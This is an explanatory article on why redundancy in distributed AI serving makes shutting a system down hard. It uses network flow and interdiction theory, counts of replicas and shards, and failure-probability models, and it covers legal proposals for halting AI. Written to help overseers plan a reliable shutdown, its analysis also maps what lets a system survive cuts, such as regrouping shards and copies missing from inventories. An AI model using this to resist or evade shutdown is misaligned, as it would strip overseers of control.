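# How redundancy in distributed computing limits the reliability of shutting down an AI system

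## What it means to sever an AI system that runs in many places

An AI system that runs on one computer is easy to switch off by cutting the power. Companies run the most capable systems on many machines in several data centres, keep several copies running, and use software that moves the work elsewhere when a machine fails. "There's no single plug to pull," as Axios put it in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* in September 2026.

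*Severing* an AI system that runs in many places means stopping it from outside, regardless of what the system does, by shutting down its machines, cutting its network links or power, or revoking its permissions. The difficulty depends on how many of these cuts are needed and how likely they are to all work.

Whether a system would resist being shut down is a separate and better known question. The essay *Can't we just unplug it?*, which grew out of a meeting with officials at the British foreign ministry, separates the mechanics of unplugging from motive. A system with no tendency to resist may still be very hard to sever, because software engineers regard a "single point of failure", a part whose loss stops everything, as a serious flaw and work to remove it. Even a system that would resist may be easy to sever if it is confined to one room.

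### How companies run a large model

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, is essentially a very large file of numbers called *weights*. To use the model, a server loads the weights into the memory of specialised processors, often graphics processing units (GPUs), and runs the calculation that turns a request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough suitable hardware can run the same model.

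The weights of a large model do not fit on one processor. Operators usually split the model over a group of processors, then duplicate the group many times to serve more users, as described in *Tackling the Data-Parallel Load Balancing Bottleneck in LLM Serving* (2026). Each piece of the model, called a *shard*, is useless without the other pieces, but each complete copy, called a *replica*, can work on its own. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, the AI company Anthropic spreads each of its Claude models "across tens of chips or more". It offered Claude through its own service and through the clouds of Amazon and Google, on three different families of chip. Anthropic first deployed a fix for one routing fault on 4 September. The fix had reached the company's own platforms and Google's cloud by 16 September, but had not fully reached Amazon's when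 the company wrote the postmortem. The pace of a careful software update does not show how quickly an emergency order could be carried out, but the delay suggests that a single model can run on several platforms, each of which needs its own intervention.

A *load balancer* is software that assigns each incoming request to a replica with room for it. Balancers can also work across data centres. *SkyWalker* (2025) describes a design in which each region has its own balancer, which either sends a request to a nearby replica or forwards it to a balancer in another region.

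Severing such a system depends above all on the *control plane*, the part of the service that starts, stops and directs the machines doing the work. *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which a gateway receives requests and keeps the text of each one in progress. A controller tracks how busy each replica is and where the backup of each request's half-finished work is stored. When a replica fails, the controller sends its interrupted requests to the surviving replicas while the failed one reloads its weights. A control plane is the closest thing the operator has to an off switch, since one command there can reach every replica it manages. But it makes shutdown harder for anyone else. Cao and colleagues built theirs to recover from the loss of a replica whatever the cause, so it would treat a machine unplugged by an outsider as another failure.

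This redundancy exists because hardware often fails, not to frustrate a shutdown. *Making MoE-based LLM Inference Resilient with Tarragon* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a service on 40 server machines with eight GPUs each. If each machine works 99.5% of the time and machines fail independently, the chance that at least one is down at any moment is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18%. A service that stopped whenever one machine did would be too unreliable to be useful, so engineers built services that keep running when machines fail.

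When some replicas of an AI system fail, the others can keep the service running, though more slowly. Cao and colleagues simulated clusters of 4 to 64 replicas and made a quarter of the replicas fail at once. With ordinary recovery software, the average wait for the first piece of an answer rose from about one second to between four and five seconds, and each surviving replica took on a third more work.

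Many AI systems also include an *agent* program, which calls a model repeatedly and carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running code or placing an order. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how AI systems can be halted, stresses that a model asked to send an email only outputs a request. A program with access to the email account has to send it, and that program usually runs on a different firm's servers from the model. Perez lists six places where someone could intervene: the model, the interfaces to outside tools, the program's server, the model's servers, the processors and the power supply. Different parties control them, and each halt leaves something running. If the model's provider stops answering, the program keeps running, and its earlier instructions have already been sent. If a cloud company shuts down the program's server, the model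 still serves everyone else and the program can start again elsewhere.

### A small network to think with

In network theory, the machines are *nodes* and the connections between them are *links*. A *path* is a chain of links from one node to another. A *cut* is a set of nodes or links whose removal separates one part of the network from another.

In a simple example, an AI system runs in two data centres, East and West. East has a load balancer, E, and two replicas, A and B. West has a load balancer, W, and one replica, C. Each replica consists of two machines that each hold half of the weights. A1, B1 and C1 hold the first half, and A2, B2 and C2 hold the second. Inside each data centre, every machine has a link to every other. E and W have a link to each other, and each has a link to the internet.

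Now somebody cuts the link between E and the internet. Requests for A and B come in through W instead and cross over to E. If A1 burns out, the balancers send A's share of the work to B and C. This is *self-routing*, finding a new path or host automatically when one is lost. *Towards Resiliency in Large Language Model Serving with KevlarFlow* (2026) aims to extend it far enough to make a serving system a "self-healing fabric".

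Isolating this small system from the outside world requires cutting both E's and W's links to the internet. If only one link is cut, traffic can still get through the other.

### Four things that "shutdown" can mean

People use "shutdown" for at least four different goals, and the number of cuts needed depends heavily on which one they mean.

| Goal | What must be true | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
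| Isolation | Nothing passes between the system and the outside | A complete system, still running |
| Splitting | Nothing passes between the system's parts | Parts that still run and still reach the outside |
| Halting | No machine or group of machines is running the system | Stored weights, ready to load |
| Erasure | No copy exists from which anyone could start the system again | The effects it has already had |

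Erasing an AI system requires halting it, because a running model holds its weights in memory, where someone could copy them. Halting the system also isolates and splits it for as long as the halt lasts, because machines that aren't running anything don't send data. For an agent, this is true only if the halt covers the agent program as well as the model.

Isolating the system from the internet does not necessarily split it, or vice versa. With both internet links cut, East and West can still exchange messages over the link between E and W. Splitting East from West requires cutting that link and one of the internet links, because otherwise they can still reach each other through the internet. The half that keeps its internet link then continues to serve users.

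A system can therefore be completely isolated without being erased at all. A data centre with no outside connection still has power, disks and a full set of weights, so the system can operate as before once someone restores the connection. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, builds an emergency framework around this difference. *Containment* takes away a system's freedom to operate, while *threat neutralization* removes the danger. A contained system may lie dormant and start again when the emergency measures end, so Gruetzemacher wants neutralization finished before anyone relaxes those measures.

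Erasure also requires a different sort of proof, because an inspector can check that a known machine is off but cannot inspect a copy whose existence is unknown. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that even if a developer had shared a model's weights with only a limited group, confirming that no one had copied them further would be extremely difficult. Location matters for halting as well. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) rates shutdown as technically fairly straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, and much harder once it has spread to personal computers.

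Lawmakers have mostly sought less than erasure. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, lists stopping a model's computation, ending user access, suspending particular accounts and "shut down" as separate actions, and does not define the last. A company under an emergency order would have to preserve the weights, which rules out erasure but is sensible if the order might be a mistake (the bill gives the company 48 hours to ask for reconsideration). California's vetoed bill SB 1047 defined a "full shutdown", which, as Perez notes, covered the model and those derivatives that the developer controlled. It would not have covered a stolen copy. Companies also withdraw models and bring them back, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Some engineers aim for something between halting and erasure, in which copies survive but cannot run without a permission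 that expires.

### Replicas, shards and the smallest working fragment

If a model runs as a single replica with no spare copy of any shard, losing one shard stops the whole model. Cao and colleagues make the same point about real hardware, where the failure of any one GPU in a replica disables the whole replica. If the model instead runs as a hundred replicas and any one suffices, all hundred have to stop, because stopping ninety-nine leaves the system slower but still running.

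Real services combine replication and sharding. Suppose a system has *r* replicas of *k* shards each, with one shard per machine, no spares and no way to mix shards from different replicas. A person who knows the layout can halt the system by removing *r* machines, one from each replica. A person who doesn't know it could remove *k*(*r* − 1) machines and still leave one replica whole, so only removing *k*(*r* − 1) + 1 machines guarantees a stop. In the East and West example, three well-chosen machines are enough, but without knowledge of the layout it takes five of the six. With a hundred replicas of eight shards, the two numbers are 100 and 793, so most of the 793 removals are needed only because the person doesn't know the layout. These figures are calculated, not measured on a real deployment.

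The count changes if the software can regroup what is left. If someone switches off A1, B2 and C1, every replica loses half its weights. But B1 and A2 are still running in East and together hold the whole model, so the system can run again if the software can pair them. A reliable halt then requires removing every holder of the same half, such as A1, B1 and C1.

*Surviving Partial Rank Failures in Wide Expert-Parallel MoE Inference* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that repairs a group of GPU processes after some of them fail. The group runs a type of model that consists partly of many sub-networks called experts, which operators spread over dozens of GPUs. With conventional software, losing one process forced a full restart that made the service unavailable for 348 seconds. The new software finds copies of the missing experts on another GPU or in ordinary memory, loads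 them onto the surviving processes and resumes after 11 seconds. It recovered from the loss of up to sixteen processes at once, with interruptions of 6 to 21 seconds. Every expert must be on at least one active process for the service to resume. Losing a shard therefore stops the system only if the shard can't be replaced, and a spare copy in a nearby machine's memory is enough to replace it.

Whether a system has been severed depends on its *smallest working fragment*, the smallest connected group of machines on which it can still run usefully. In the East and West network with regrouping, this is any two connected machines that hold different halves. In *FailSafe*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025) kept a model serving on an eight-GPU machine after as many as three GPUs had failed, so the smallest working fragment there was five GPUs or fewer. What counts as useful is partly a matter of judgement.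 Customers would not use a chatbot that takes ten minutes to reply, but an agent on a week-long task might lose little by running at that pace.

For an agent, the fragment has to contain more than a model. It needs a running copy of the program, a replica that will answer it and a valid account on whatever services it uses. Like shards, each of these is essential and may have spares. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, draw the related distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to. Stopping one instance ends the wider activity only if the remaining parts depend on it or someone can interrupt them too. They do not think that distribution by itself makes a system uncontrollable, and the shard arithmetic supports this view, because a system spread over a thousand machines can still depend on one account that has no spare.

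The size of the smallest working fragment also determines whether splitting a system halts it. The system stops if every remaining piece is too small to run the model, even with the power on everywhere, but it keeps running if any piece is large enough.

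## Theory: how many cuts a known network requires

In the East and West network, two cuts isolate the system because it has two separate routes to the internet. A theorem from the 1950s extends this count to any fully mapped network. It gives the set of removals that separates one point from another with the least total effort, and a computer can find that set quickly. The problem becomes much harder when the planner has the resources for only some of those removals.

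### The largest flow and the smallest cut

The theorem came out of planning for air attacks on railways. In 1955 T. E. Harris and the retired general F. S. Ross wrote a secret report for the US Air Force on how to interrupt Soviet rail traffic into Eastern Europe. According to Schrijver (2012), in *On the History of the Transportation and Maximum Flow Problems*, they drew the railways as 44 nodes and 105 links, estimated how much freight each link could carry, and worked out how to send as much freight as possible across the network, which came to 163,000 tons. They also marked as "the bottleneck" a set of links that separated the two regions and had a combined capacity of exactly 163,000 tons.

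Because the two numbers match, neither could be improved. No more freight could fit through the bottleneck, and any set of links whose removal separated the regions needed a capacity of at least 163,000 tons, because all the freight had to cross it.

Consider a network in which traffic starts at one node, the *source*, and ends at another, the *sink*. Each link has a *capacity*, the most it can carry. Ford and Fulkerson, working at the RAND Corporation, proved the *max-flow min-cut theorem* in *Maximal Flow Through a Network* (1956). It states that in any such network, the largest possible flow from source to sink equals the smallest total capacity of any set of links whose removal separates them.

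No flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, because all traffic has to cross every cut. To show that some cut has capacity equal to the maximum flow, Ford and Fulkerson look at the links that are full in every maximum flow. Suppose some path from source to sink avoided all of them. Each link on that path would then have room to spare in at least one maximum flow. The average of those flows is also a maximum flow, and it has room on every link of the path at once, so it could carry more, which is a contradiction. The always-full links must therefore block every path. Some of them may lie one behind another, so adding up their capacities would count the same traffic twice. Ford and Fulkerson therefore keep only those that traffic can reach from the source through links with room to spare. These still block every path, and each unit of traffic crosses them exactly once, so their total capacity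 equals the maximum flow.

An older result concerns the number of cuts instead of their capacity. *An introduction to graph theory* (2023) explains it with four routes from Philadelphia to New York that share no stretch of road. Each roadblock closes at most one route, so three roadblocks always leave a way through. Karl Menger proved the converse in 1927, that if no three roadblocks are enough, four routes with no shared road must exist. *Menger's theorem* is that the largest number of separate paths between two points equals the smallest number of links that must be cut to separate them. It follows from the flow theorem when every link has capacity 1, because the largest flow then equals the largest number of separate paths, and the capacity of a cut equals the number of links in it. The same method gives the number of machines that must be removed if each machine is represented as an entrance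 and an exit joined by a link of capacity 1.

The two theorems let people check a shutdown plan without trusting whoever wrote it. Anyone who thinks that five cuts will isolate a system can list them, and anyone who disagrees can try to list six paths that share nothing, but only one of the two lists can be correct.

### Fourteen machines in four stages

Suppose a model consists of four stages that every request must pass through in order. Three machines hold stage one, five hold stage two, two hold stage three, and four hold stage four. Each machine has a link to every machine in the next stage. A coordinator sends requests to stage one and collects the answers from stage four.

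A request can take any of 3 × 5 × 2 × 4 = 120 routes, but every route goes through one of the two machines in stage three, so removing those two stops the model. Removing only one machine is never enough, because there are two routes that share no machine. The minimum number of cuts is therefore two, and the other 118 routes don't increase it.

Disconnecting this network takes more cuts if the operator cuts links instead of switching off machines. The two machines in stage three have ten incoming links and eight outgoing links. The smallest set of links that disconnects the network is the three between the coordinator and stage one, and cutting those leaves all fourteen machines switched on.

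Operators already use the same mathematics for the opposite purpose. *Helix* (Mei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes software that serves language models on clusters of 24 to 42 machines with different kinds of GPU, some of them in different regions. The software represents the cluster as a flow network, with capacities in tokens (short pieces of text) per second, and assigns the model's layers to machines to make the maximum flow as large as possible. By the max-flow min-cut theorem, this also makes the smallest cut as large as possible in tokens per second, but it doesn't necessarily increase the number of machines in that cut. In one layout discussed in the paper, a single fast GPU serves some of the layers alone while several slower ones share the rest. The stages are perfectly balanced, but losing the fast GPU would stop the model.

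The coordinator is another obvious target, and Mei and colleagues describe a serving cluster as generally having one. The theorems don't cover its removal because they treat the source and the sink as fixed. A planner must therefore determine separately whether someone could remove the coordinator and how soon the operator could replace it.

The count of two also depends on each machine keeping its stage. The table shows how many of the fourteen machines a planner with a full map must remove at once if machines do not keep their stages. These numbers are calculated from the definitions, not measured.

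| What the machines can do | Removals that stop the model |
|---|---|
| Each holds one fixed stage, split 3, 5, 2, 4 | 2 |
| Each holds one fixed stage, split 4, 4, 3, 3 | 3 |
| Any machine can load any one stage | 11 |
| Any machine can load any two stages | 13 |
| Every machine holds the whole model | 14 |

Moving machines between stages in advance makes the model only slightly harder to stop, since with fourteen machines at least one stage will have three or fewer. Reloading lost shards on other machines makes it much harder. If any machine can take over any stage, the model runs as long as four machines survive, so stopping it takes eleven removals. In general, if the smallest working fragment has *f* machines, and any *f* of the *m* machines can form one, stopping the model takes *m* − *f* + 1 removals.

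If the only copies of stage three are on its two machines, removing both still stops the model, however flexible the other twelve are. If a single storage server holds the spare copies, the planner must remove that server as well, for a total of three removals. So the number of removals required rises from 2 to 11 only if the spare copies are also hard to remove.

Some systems strengthen their weakest stage without anyone planning for a shutdown. Mei and colleagues explain that in Petals, which runs language models on volunteers' GPUs, a new machine joins the stage with the least computing capacity. In the example, a fifteenth machine would join stage three, and a shutdown would then require three removals instead of two.

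### When the budget is too small

The theorems give the price of a complete separation. A planner who can't pay that price may still want to do as much damage as possible, which is the problem of interdiction. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2018), in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction*, define it as follows. A network has nodes *V* and links *E*. Each link *e* has a capacity *u*(*e*) and a removal cost *c*(*e*). The planner has a budget *B* and chooses a set *R* of links with total cost *c*(*R*) ≤ *B*. The operator then sends as much traffic as possible from source to sink through the links that remain. The planner wants the set *R* that makes this remaining maximum flow as small as possible:

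min over all *R* with *c*(*R*) ≤ *B* of maxflow(*V*, *E* ∖ *R*)

The cost of a cut can be measured in money, staff or court orders, or set to 1 for every cut. Interdiction research mostly concerns drug routes, supply lines and power grids, so applying its results to AI is an inference from the mathematics. The inference is fairly safe where a cluster behaves like a flow network, as it does in Helix.

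If some cut costs no more than *B*, the planner should remove all of it, and finding it is easy. If every cut costs more than *B*, Chestnut and Zenklusen point out that the cheapest cut may be unrelated to the best plan. Suppose three cables of capacity 10 join a data centre to an exchange, and four cables with capacities 20, 20, 1 and 1 join the exchange to the users. Each cable costs 1 to cut, and the full flow is 30. With a budget of 3, the planner cuts the three cables at the data centre and stops everything. With a budget of 2, the best plan is to cut the two cables of capacity 20 between the exchange and the users, which leaves a flow of 2. Cutting two of the three data-centre cables instead would leave a flow of 10, five times as much.

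A planner therefore can't build the best plan one cut at a time, and needs to know the budget before starting. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, wrote for military commanders who don't know how many aircraft they will have. Their method computes the best plan for every budget ahead of time, to within a small tolerance. Officials preparing to shut down an AI system could do the same, since they can't know how many operators will respond.

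### How hard interdiction is, and for whom

There is always a best plan that removes links from only one cut. Once the planner has chosen that cut, picking links from it is a *knapsack problem*, like packing the most valuable load into a bag with a weight limit. Computers handle this well when the numbers are small. Choosing the cut is difficult because a large network usually has an enormous number of them.

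R. Kevin Wood proved in 1993 that interdiction is *strongly NP-complete*, even if every link takes one unit of effort to remove. Nobody has a method that is fast on every large case of an NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one such problem would give a fast method for all of them. "Strongly" means that the problem stays hard even when all the efforts and capacities are small numbers. Royset and Wood describe cutting all the flow with the least effort as a simpler version of the problem, and the flow theorem solves that version quickly.

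Approximate answers are hard to guarantee too. Chestnut and Zenklusen show that approximating interdiction can't be much easier than the *densest k-subgraph* problem, which asks for the *k* nodes of a network with the most links among them. Researchers have worked on that problem since the 1990s, and the best known method can still miss the optimum by a factor of roughly the fourth root of the network's size. The result also holds if the planner removes machines instead of links. It can even be hard to tell whether a given budget is enough to reduce the flow at all.

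Chestnut and Zenklusen also give the first approximation method for the problem with a proven guarantee. On a network of *n* nodes, its plan leaves at most 2(*n* − 1) times as much flow as the best plan would. With 30 nodes that is a factor of 58, so if the best plan would leave 1% of the traffic, the method might leave 58%. This guarantee is too weak to rely on in an emergency, although the method may do much better on a particular network. If the budget covers a complete cut, the best plan leaves no flow, so the method's plan leaves none either.

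*Interdicting Structured Combinatorial Optimization Problems with {0,1}-Objectives* (Chestnut and Zenklusen, 2018) extends a method with a different guarantee. The method may return a plan within the budget that leaves at most twice the flow of the best plan. Otherwise, it returns a plan at least as good as the best one, but at up to twice the budget. The planner can't choose which, so the second result is only helpful if more money or people can be found.

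The hardness results should matter little to a planner with a few dozen sites, because they describe how the work grows as networks grow without limit, and they concern the worst networks of each size. With 40 sites there are 658,008 ways to choose five to remove, and an ordinary computer can try them all, calculating the remaining flow each time. For ten removals there are about 848 million combinations. A large machine can still try them all, and specialised software can rule out most of them without trying them.

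On larger networks, software that finds the best plan exactly may not finish in time. Zhang, Lee and Modiano (2019), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Computing Networks*, tested such software on a map of an American telecommunications network with 170 nodes and 230 links. They chose ten pairs of endpoints and allowed ten minutes per problem. When the cost of a removal equalled the capacity removed, the software failed to finish for two of the ten pairs. When costs were unrelated to capacity, it failed for nine. A simple method that repeatedly takes the most useful removal finished within 5 seconds in the easier setting, and left on average 7.7% more flow than the best plan where the best plan was known. In an emergency, an official would probably be right to accept that small loss.

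Interdiction is also easier on a *planar* network, one that can be drawn on a flat sheet without any links crossing. Separating the source from the sink then means drawing a closed loop around the source and cutting every link it crosses, so finding a good cut amounts to finding a short loop. Zenklusen (2018), in *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs*, explains that with one source and one sink the problem is only weakly NP-complete, which means that fast methods exist as long as the costs and capacities are not huge numbers. Zenklusen extends these methods to the removal of nodes. It was an open question whether planar networks with several sources and sinks are equally manageable.

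Long-distance cable and railway networks are often close to planar, but the network inside a data centre usually isn't. In the fourteen-machine example, the links between stages one and two include the same pattern as the old puzzle of connecting three houses to gas, water and electricity without crossing any pipes. That puzzle has no solution on a flat sheet of paper, so these links alone make the network non-planar.

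### Splitting a system into three or more parts

Menger's theorem holds for two endpoints, but it doesn't extend to splitting a system into three or more parts that can't reach each other. Suppose three data centres each connect to their own router, and the three routers connect to one another. Any path between two data centres passes through at least two of the three routers, so any two paths share a router, and the largest number of separate paths is one. But removing one router leaves the other two data centres connected, so separating all three takes two removals. *A survey on the generalized connectivity of graphs* (2012) gives a network with the same numbers, one path and two removals, as a counterexample to the natural extension of Menger's theorem.

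Ford and Fulkerson had already noticed a similar failure for flows. When several sources each send traffic only to their own sink, the smallest cut can be larger than the largest flow. In their example, the cut is 4 and the flow is 3. In such cases, someone who estimates the number of cuts by counting separate paths or measuring traffic will set the budget too low. Interdiction with a limited budget is also NP-hard for traffic among three or more groups of nodes, according to *The multi-terminal maximum-flow network-interdiction problem*.

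### Removing processors as well as links

Nodes in an ordinary flow network only forward traffic, but in the computing networks that Zhang and colleagues studied, some processor must also handle each request on its way from a source to a sink. A planner can stop a request by cutting a link on its route or by disabling the processor. A machine whose processor is disabled can still forward traffic. They studied cloud computing in general, but their description also fits an AI service that sends a prompt to a replica and returns the answer.

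They found that combining the two kinds of removal can take far less effort than using either alone. Their example has two parallel routes. One has links of capacity 10 and processors with a combined capacity of 2, and the other has links of capacity 1 and processors with a combined capacity of 20. If removing each unit of capacity takes one unit of effort, cutting only links takes 10 + 1 = 11 units, and disabling only processors takes 2 + 20 = 22. Disabling the processors on the first route and cutting a link on the second takes 2 + 1 = 3. A telecommunications regulator who can order cables cut and an official with power over data centres could therefore stop this system with much less effort together than either could alone.

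The smallest cut and the largest flow no longer have to be equal. Zhang and colleagues explain why by drawing two copies of the map, one for requests that still need processing and one for finished answers. Each processor is a link from the first copy to the second. A real cable appears in both copies, and the same traffic may use it twice, on the way to the processor and on the way back. Each unit of finished work then takes up two units of the cable's capacity. The smallest mixed cut can therefore be up to twice the largest flow.

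With more than one processor, even finding the minimum complete cut is NP-hard, unlike in the railway problem. But Zhang and colleagues give a fast method that finds a cut at most twice the minimum. If the planner can remove only processors, the problem is trivial, because every processor on any route must be removed. This matches the last row of the table, where fourteen machines each hold the whole model and all fourteen must be removed.

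### Why slowing a system is cheaper than stopping it

So far each removal has been all or nothing. A planner might instead throttle a cable to half its capacity, or switch off some of the processors at a site. Suppose the planner can remove any fraction of a link's capacity, and removing one unit uses one unit of the budget on every link. If the smallest cut has capacity *C* and the budget is *B*, the best plan leaves a flow of max(*C* − *B*, 0).

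This follows from the max-flow min-cut theorem. Using the whole budget on the smallest cut reduces its capacity to *C* − *B*, and no flow can exceed that. No other plan does better, because every cut starts with at least *C* and loses at most *B*, so the maximum flow is always at least *C* − *B*.

Under this pricing, every unit of traffic costs the same to remove, so halving the traffic costs half as much as stopping it. This result depends on the pricing rule. If each link instead has a flat price whatever its capacity, the problem remains NP-hard, and early cuts can remove much more flow per unit of budget than later ones. In the example with the seven cables, a budget of 2 removed 93% of the flow. In computing networks, even the first pricing rule doesn't give such a simple formula. Zhang and colleagues describe a network with a flow of 1 in which the first unit of budget removes only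 half of the flow, and a complete stop costs 1.5.

This makes slowing a system appealing to anyone short of time or authority, and slowing may be enough for a chatbot. But the remaining flow measures only work per second, and an agent on a long task could continue with one replica out of a hundred.

### Choosing cuts at random

A planner can also choose cuts at random. In *randomised interdiction*, the planner assigns probabilities to different sets of *k* cuts and draws one set. The operator knows the probabilities but must choose routes before seeing the draw.

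For example, suppose three links of capacity 1 lead into a router and two links of capacity 2 lead out. If the planner cuts one link and the operator then reroutes, a flow of 2 always survives. If instead the operator must fix the routes first, and the planner then cuts one of the two outgoing links, chosen by coin toss, each route has a 50% chance of surviving. On average, at most 1.5 of the 3 units then get through.

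In *Stronger Hardness for Maximum Robust Flow and Randomized Network Interdiction* (November 2025), Matuschke proved that finding the best probabilities is hard for any fixed number of cuts greater than one. Earlier researchers had found a fast method for one cut. Ordinary interdiction with a fixed number of cuts is easy in theory because a computer can try every combination. Allowing random choices often makes such problems easier, but here it makes the problem harder. If the number of cuts isn't fixed, the problem is harder still, and Matuschke's results all but rule out the compact integer programs that planners use for the ordinary version.

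This matters less for severing an AI system, though. Surprise helps in the example only because the operator can't reroute. Self-routing removes that advantage and brings the flow back up to 2. Random choice could still be useful against a system with slow or manual rerouting.

### What the model assumes

All of these results assume that the planner has a complete and correct map. Harris and Ross doubted that they could get one. They rejected a more exact calculation method partly because, as Schrijver quotes them, "sufficiently accurate data could not be obtained". In the fourteen-machine example, a planner who doesn't know which machine holds which stage might remove ten machines and still leave one from each stage. To guarantee a stop, the planner has to remove eleven machines instead of two. Eleven is also the number required when any machine can load any stage.

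The model also assumes a fixed set of machines and links. Traffic can take any route through them, but the network cannot repair itself by adding new ones. The model further assumes that every cut succeeds. *Stochastic Network Interdiction* (Cormican, Morton and Wood, 1998) began to relax this assumption by minimising the expected flow when attempted cuts may fail.

Finally, the theory assumes that all the cuts happen at once. If someone removes one of the two machines in stage three and the software moves a machine over from stage two before the second removal, the model keeps running and the planner still has two machines to remove. If a system could replace lost machines as quickly as the repair software that Sun and colleagues tested, the two removals would have to happen within seconds of each other.

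## Theory: the chance that every cut works

Halting a service with a hundred replicas takes a hundred successful cuts, and some attempts will probably fail. A command may get lost, or a technician may switch off the wrong rack. If each attempt stops its replica with probability *q*, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* attempts work is *q*ⁿ, which shrinks quickly as *n* grows.

| Chance that one cut works | 3 replicas | 10 replicas | 100 replicas | 300 replicas |
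|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 99.99% | 99.97% | 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

So a 99% chance of stopping all hundred replicas requires cuts that fail only once in ten thousand attempts.

The same arithmetic explains why operators want replicas. If each replica is down 1% of the time, independently of the others, three replicas are all down at once one millionth of the time. Each extra replica makes a complete accidental stop a hundred times less likely. It also multiplies the chance of a complete deliberate stop by 0.99, which makes little difference with a few replicas but a large one with hundreds.

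Retrying the cuts that failed greatly raises the chance of stopping every replica. With *q* = 0.99 and a hundred replicas, one replica survives the first attempt on average, and the chance of stopping all hundred is 37%. If officials can see which replicas are still running and try those once more, with the same independent 99% chance, each replica stops with probability 1 − 0.01² = 0.9999, and the chance of stopping all hundred rises to 99%. Trying to switch off two machines in every replica has the same effect if the shards have no spares, because losing either machine stops the replica. A second attempt doesn't help if the cause of the first failure remains, such as a wrong password, and a system that repairs itself may have started new replicas in the meantime.

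### Copies missing from the inventory

Repeating a cut doesn't help with a copy that nobody knows about. Suppose an inventory lists each copy with probability *c*, independently of the others. The chance that it lists all *n* copies is *c*ⁿ, which is the upper limit on the chance that a shutdown working from the list succeeds, however good the cuts are. If *c* is 0.99 and there are a hundred copies, the chance is at most 37%. If each cut also works only 99% of the time, it falls to (0.99 × 0.99)¹⁰⁰, or 13%.

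Sienicki and Sienicki describe the same weakness without numbers. They say the argument that people can just switch off a dangerous AI system assumes that people can identify the activity in time and trace it to components within their reach. They accept that these conditions can hold, particularly for systems with clear boundaries and well-tested procedures.

A real inventory may miss copies in clusters. For example, a company might forget an entire cloud account and miss every copy in it. If a hundred copies are spread evenly over ten accounts, and the inventory misses each account 1% of the time, it is complete 90% of the time instead of 37%. But when it is incomplete, it misses at least ten copies.

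Some cuts work without a complete list of the copies. For example, cutting the power to a building also stops any unlisted copies there, unless the building has backup power.

### One lever that reaches every copy

Officials may also have a shared lever, such as a command to the control plane that stops every replica at once. Suppose the lever works with probability *s*, and if it fails, they fall back on *n* separate cuts. The chance of a complete stop is then

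*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*ⁿ

With *s* = 0.9, *q* = 0.99 and a hundred replicas, this is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.37, or about 94%. With three hundred replicas it is still above 90%. A lever that fails one time in ten is therefore much more likely to work than a hundred separate cuts, each failing one time in a hundred, are to all work. The fallback is still worth having, especially if it includes retrying each failed cut once, which raises the total for a hundred replicas to 99.9%.

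The lever has to reach every copy, but a control plane can't stop a stolen copy on somebody else's computer. The formula also assumes that whatever disables the lever doesn't affect the separate cuts. If officials lose their login details for the control plane and need the same details to reach the individual machines, the fallback adds nothing and the chance is only 90%.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety work at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that even a fairly small common cause of failure can account for most of the chance that two safety barriers both fail. It recommends barriers that rely on different technologies, signal paths or power sources. For an AI system, this might mean pairing a software command with a physical circuit breaker that works without the company's network.

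### How engineers estimate common causes

A *common-cause failure* is one event that disables many supposedly independent parts at once. The usual way to estimate its effect is the *beta-factor model*, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that the model splits the failure rate λ of each part in two:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The part (1 − β)λ covers failures that affect one component alone, and βλ covers failures that disable all the components together. So β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause.

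Suppose officials have two levers that each fail 1% of the time, and β is 10%. A common cause disables both levers 0.1% of the time, and separate failures coincide about 0.008% of the time. The two levers therefore fail together about 0.11% of the time, about eleven times as often as if they were independent. Adding a third lever of the same kind would hardly help, because in this model a common cause disables that one too.

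Engineers often have to estimate β by judgement. The international safety standard IEC 61508 has a checklist of 37 questions on topics such as physical separation and staff training. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 5% for the logic units of a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for its sensors and for the devices that carry out the action. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that many of the questions are ambiguous and that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary.

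The nuclear industry has better data. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more detailed model that counts how often one cause disables exactly two components, exactly three, and so on. In one set of pump data, about 1.1% of failures disabled two pumps at once. Among failures with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures, the figure was 3.5%. Even in this industry, new data is becoming scarce, because recorded common-cause events at American plants fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020. The paper describes estimates for digital control systems as work in progress. AI shutdowns are rarer still, so any β for them would be mostly guesswork.

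Common causes also affect the AI service itself. If each of a hundred replicas is down 1% of the time and β is 10%, all hundred are down together 0.1% of the time. With independent failures, this would essentially never happen. Large cloud outages show that such shared weaknesses exist. Reliability engineers try to remove them, and officials can no longer use the ones they remove to shut the service down.

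### Why independence is probably the wrong assumption

The figure of 37% for a hundred cuts depends on the cuts failing independently of one another. Without that assumption, if each cut works 99% of the time, the chance that they all work could be anything from 0 to 99%.

The upper end applies if the cuts always succeed or fail together, for example because one command carries them all out. The lower end applies if, for example, there are a hundred sites but only enough technicians for 99, and the site left out is chosen at random. Each site then has a 99% chance of being shut down, but one always keeps running.

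Real cuts are unlikely to be independent because they have much in common. Rausand and Lundteigen list *coupling factors* such as shared software, staff, procedures and location. Attempts to stop replicas of one model could easily share all of these except location. Cuts can also be negatively correlated, because engineers who are busy at one site can't help at another, and a successful cut may alert someone who then protects the remaining copies.

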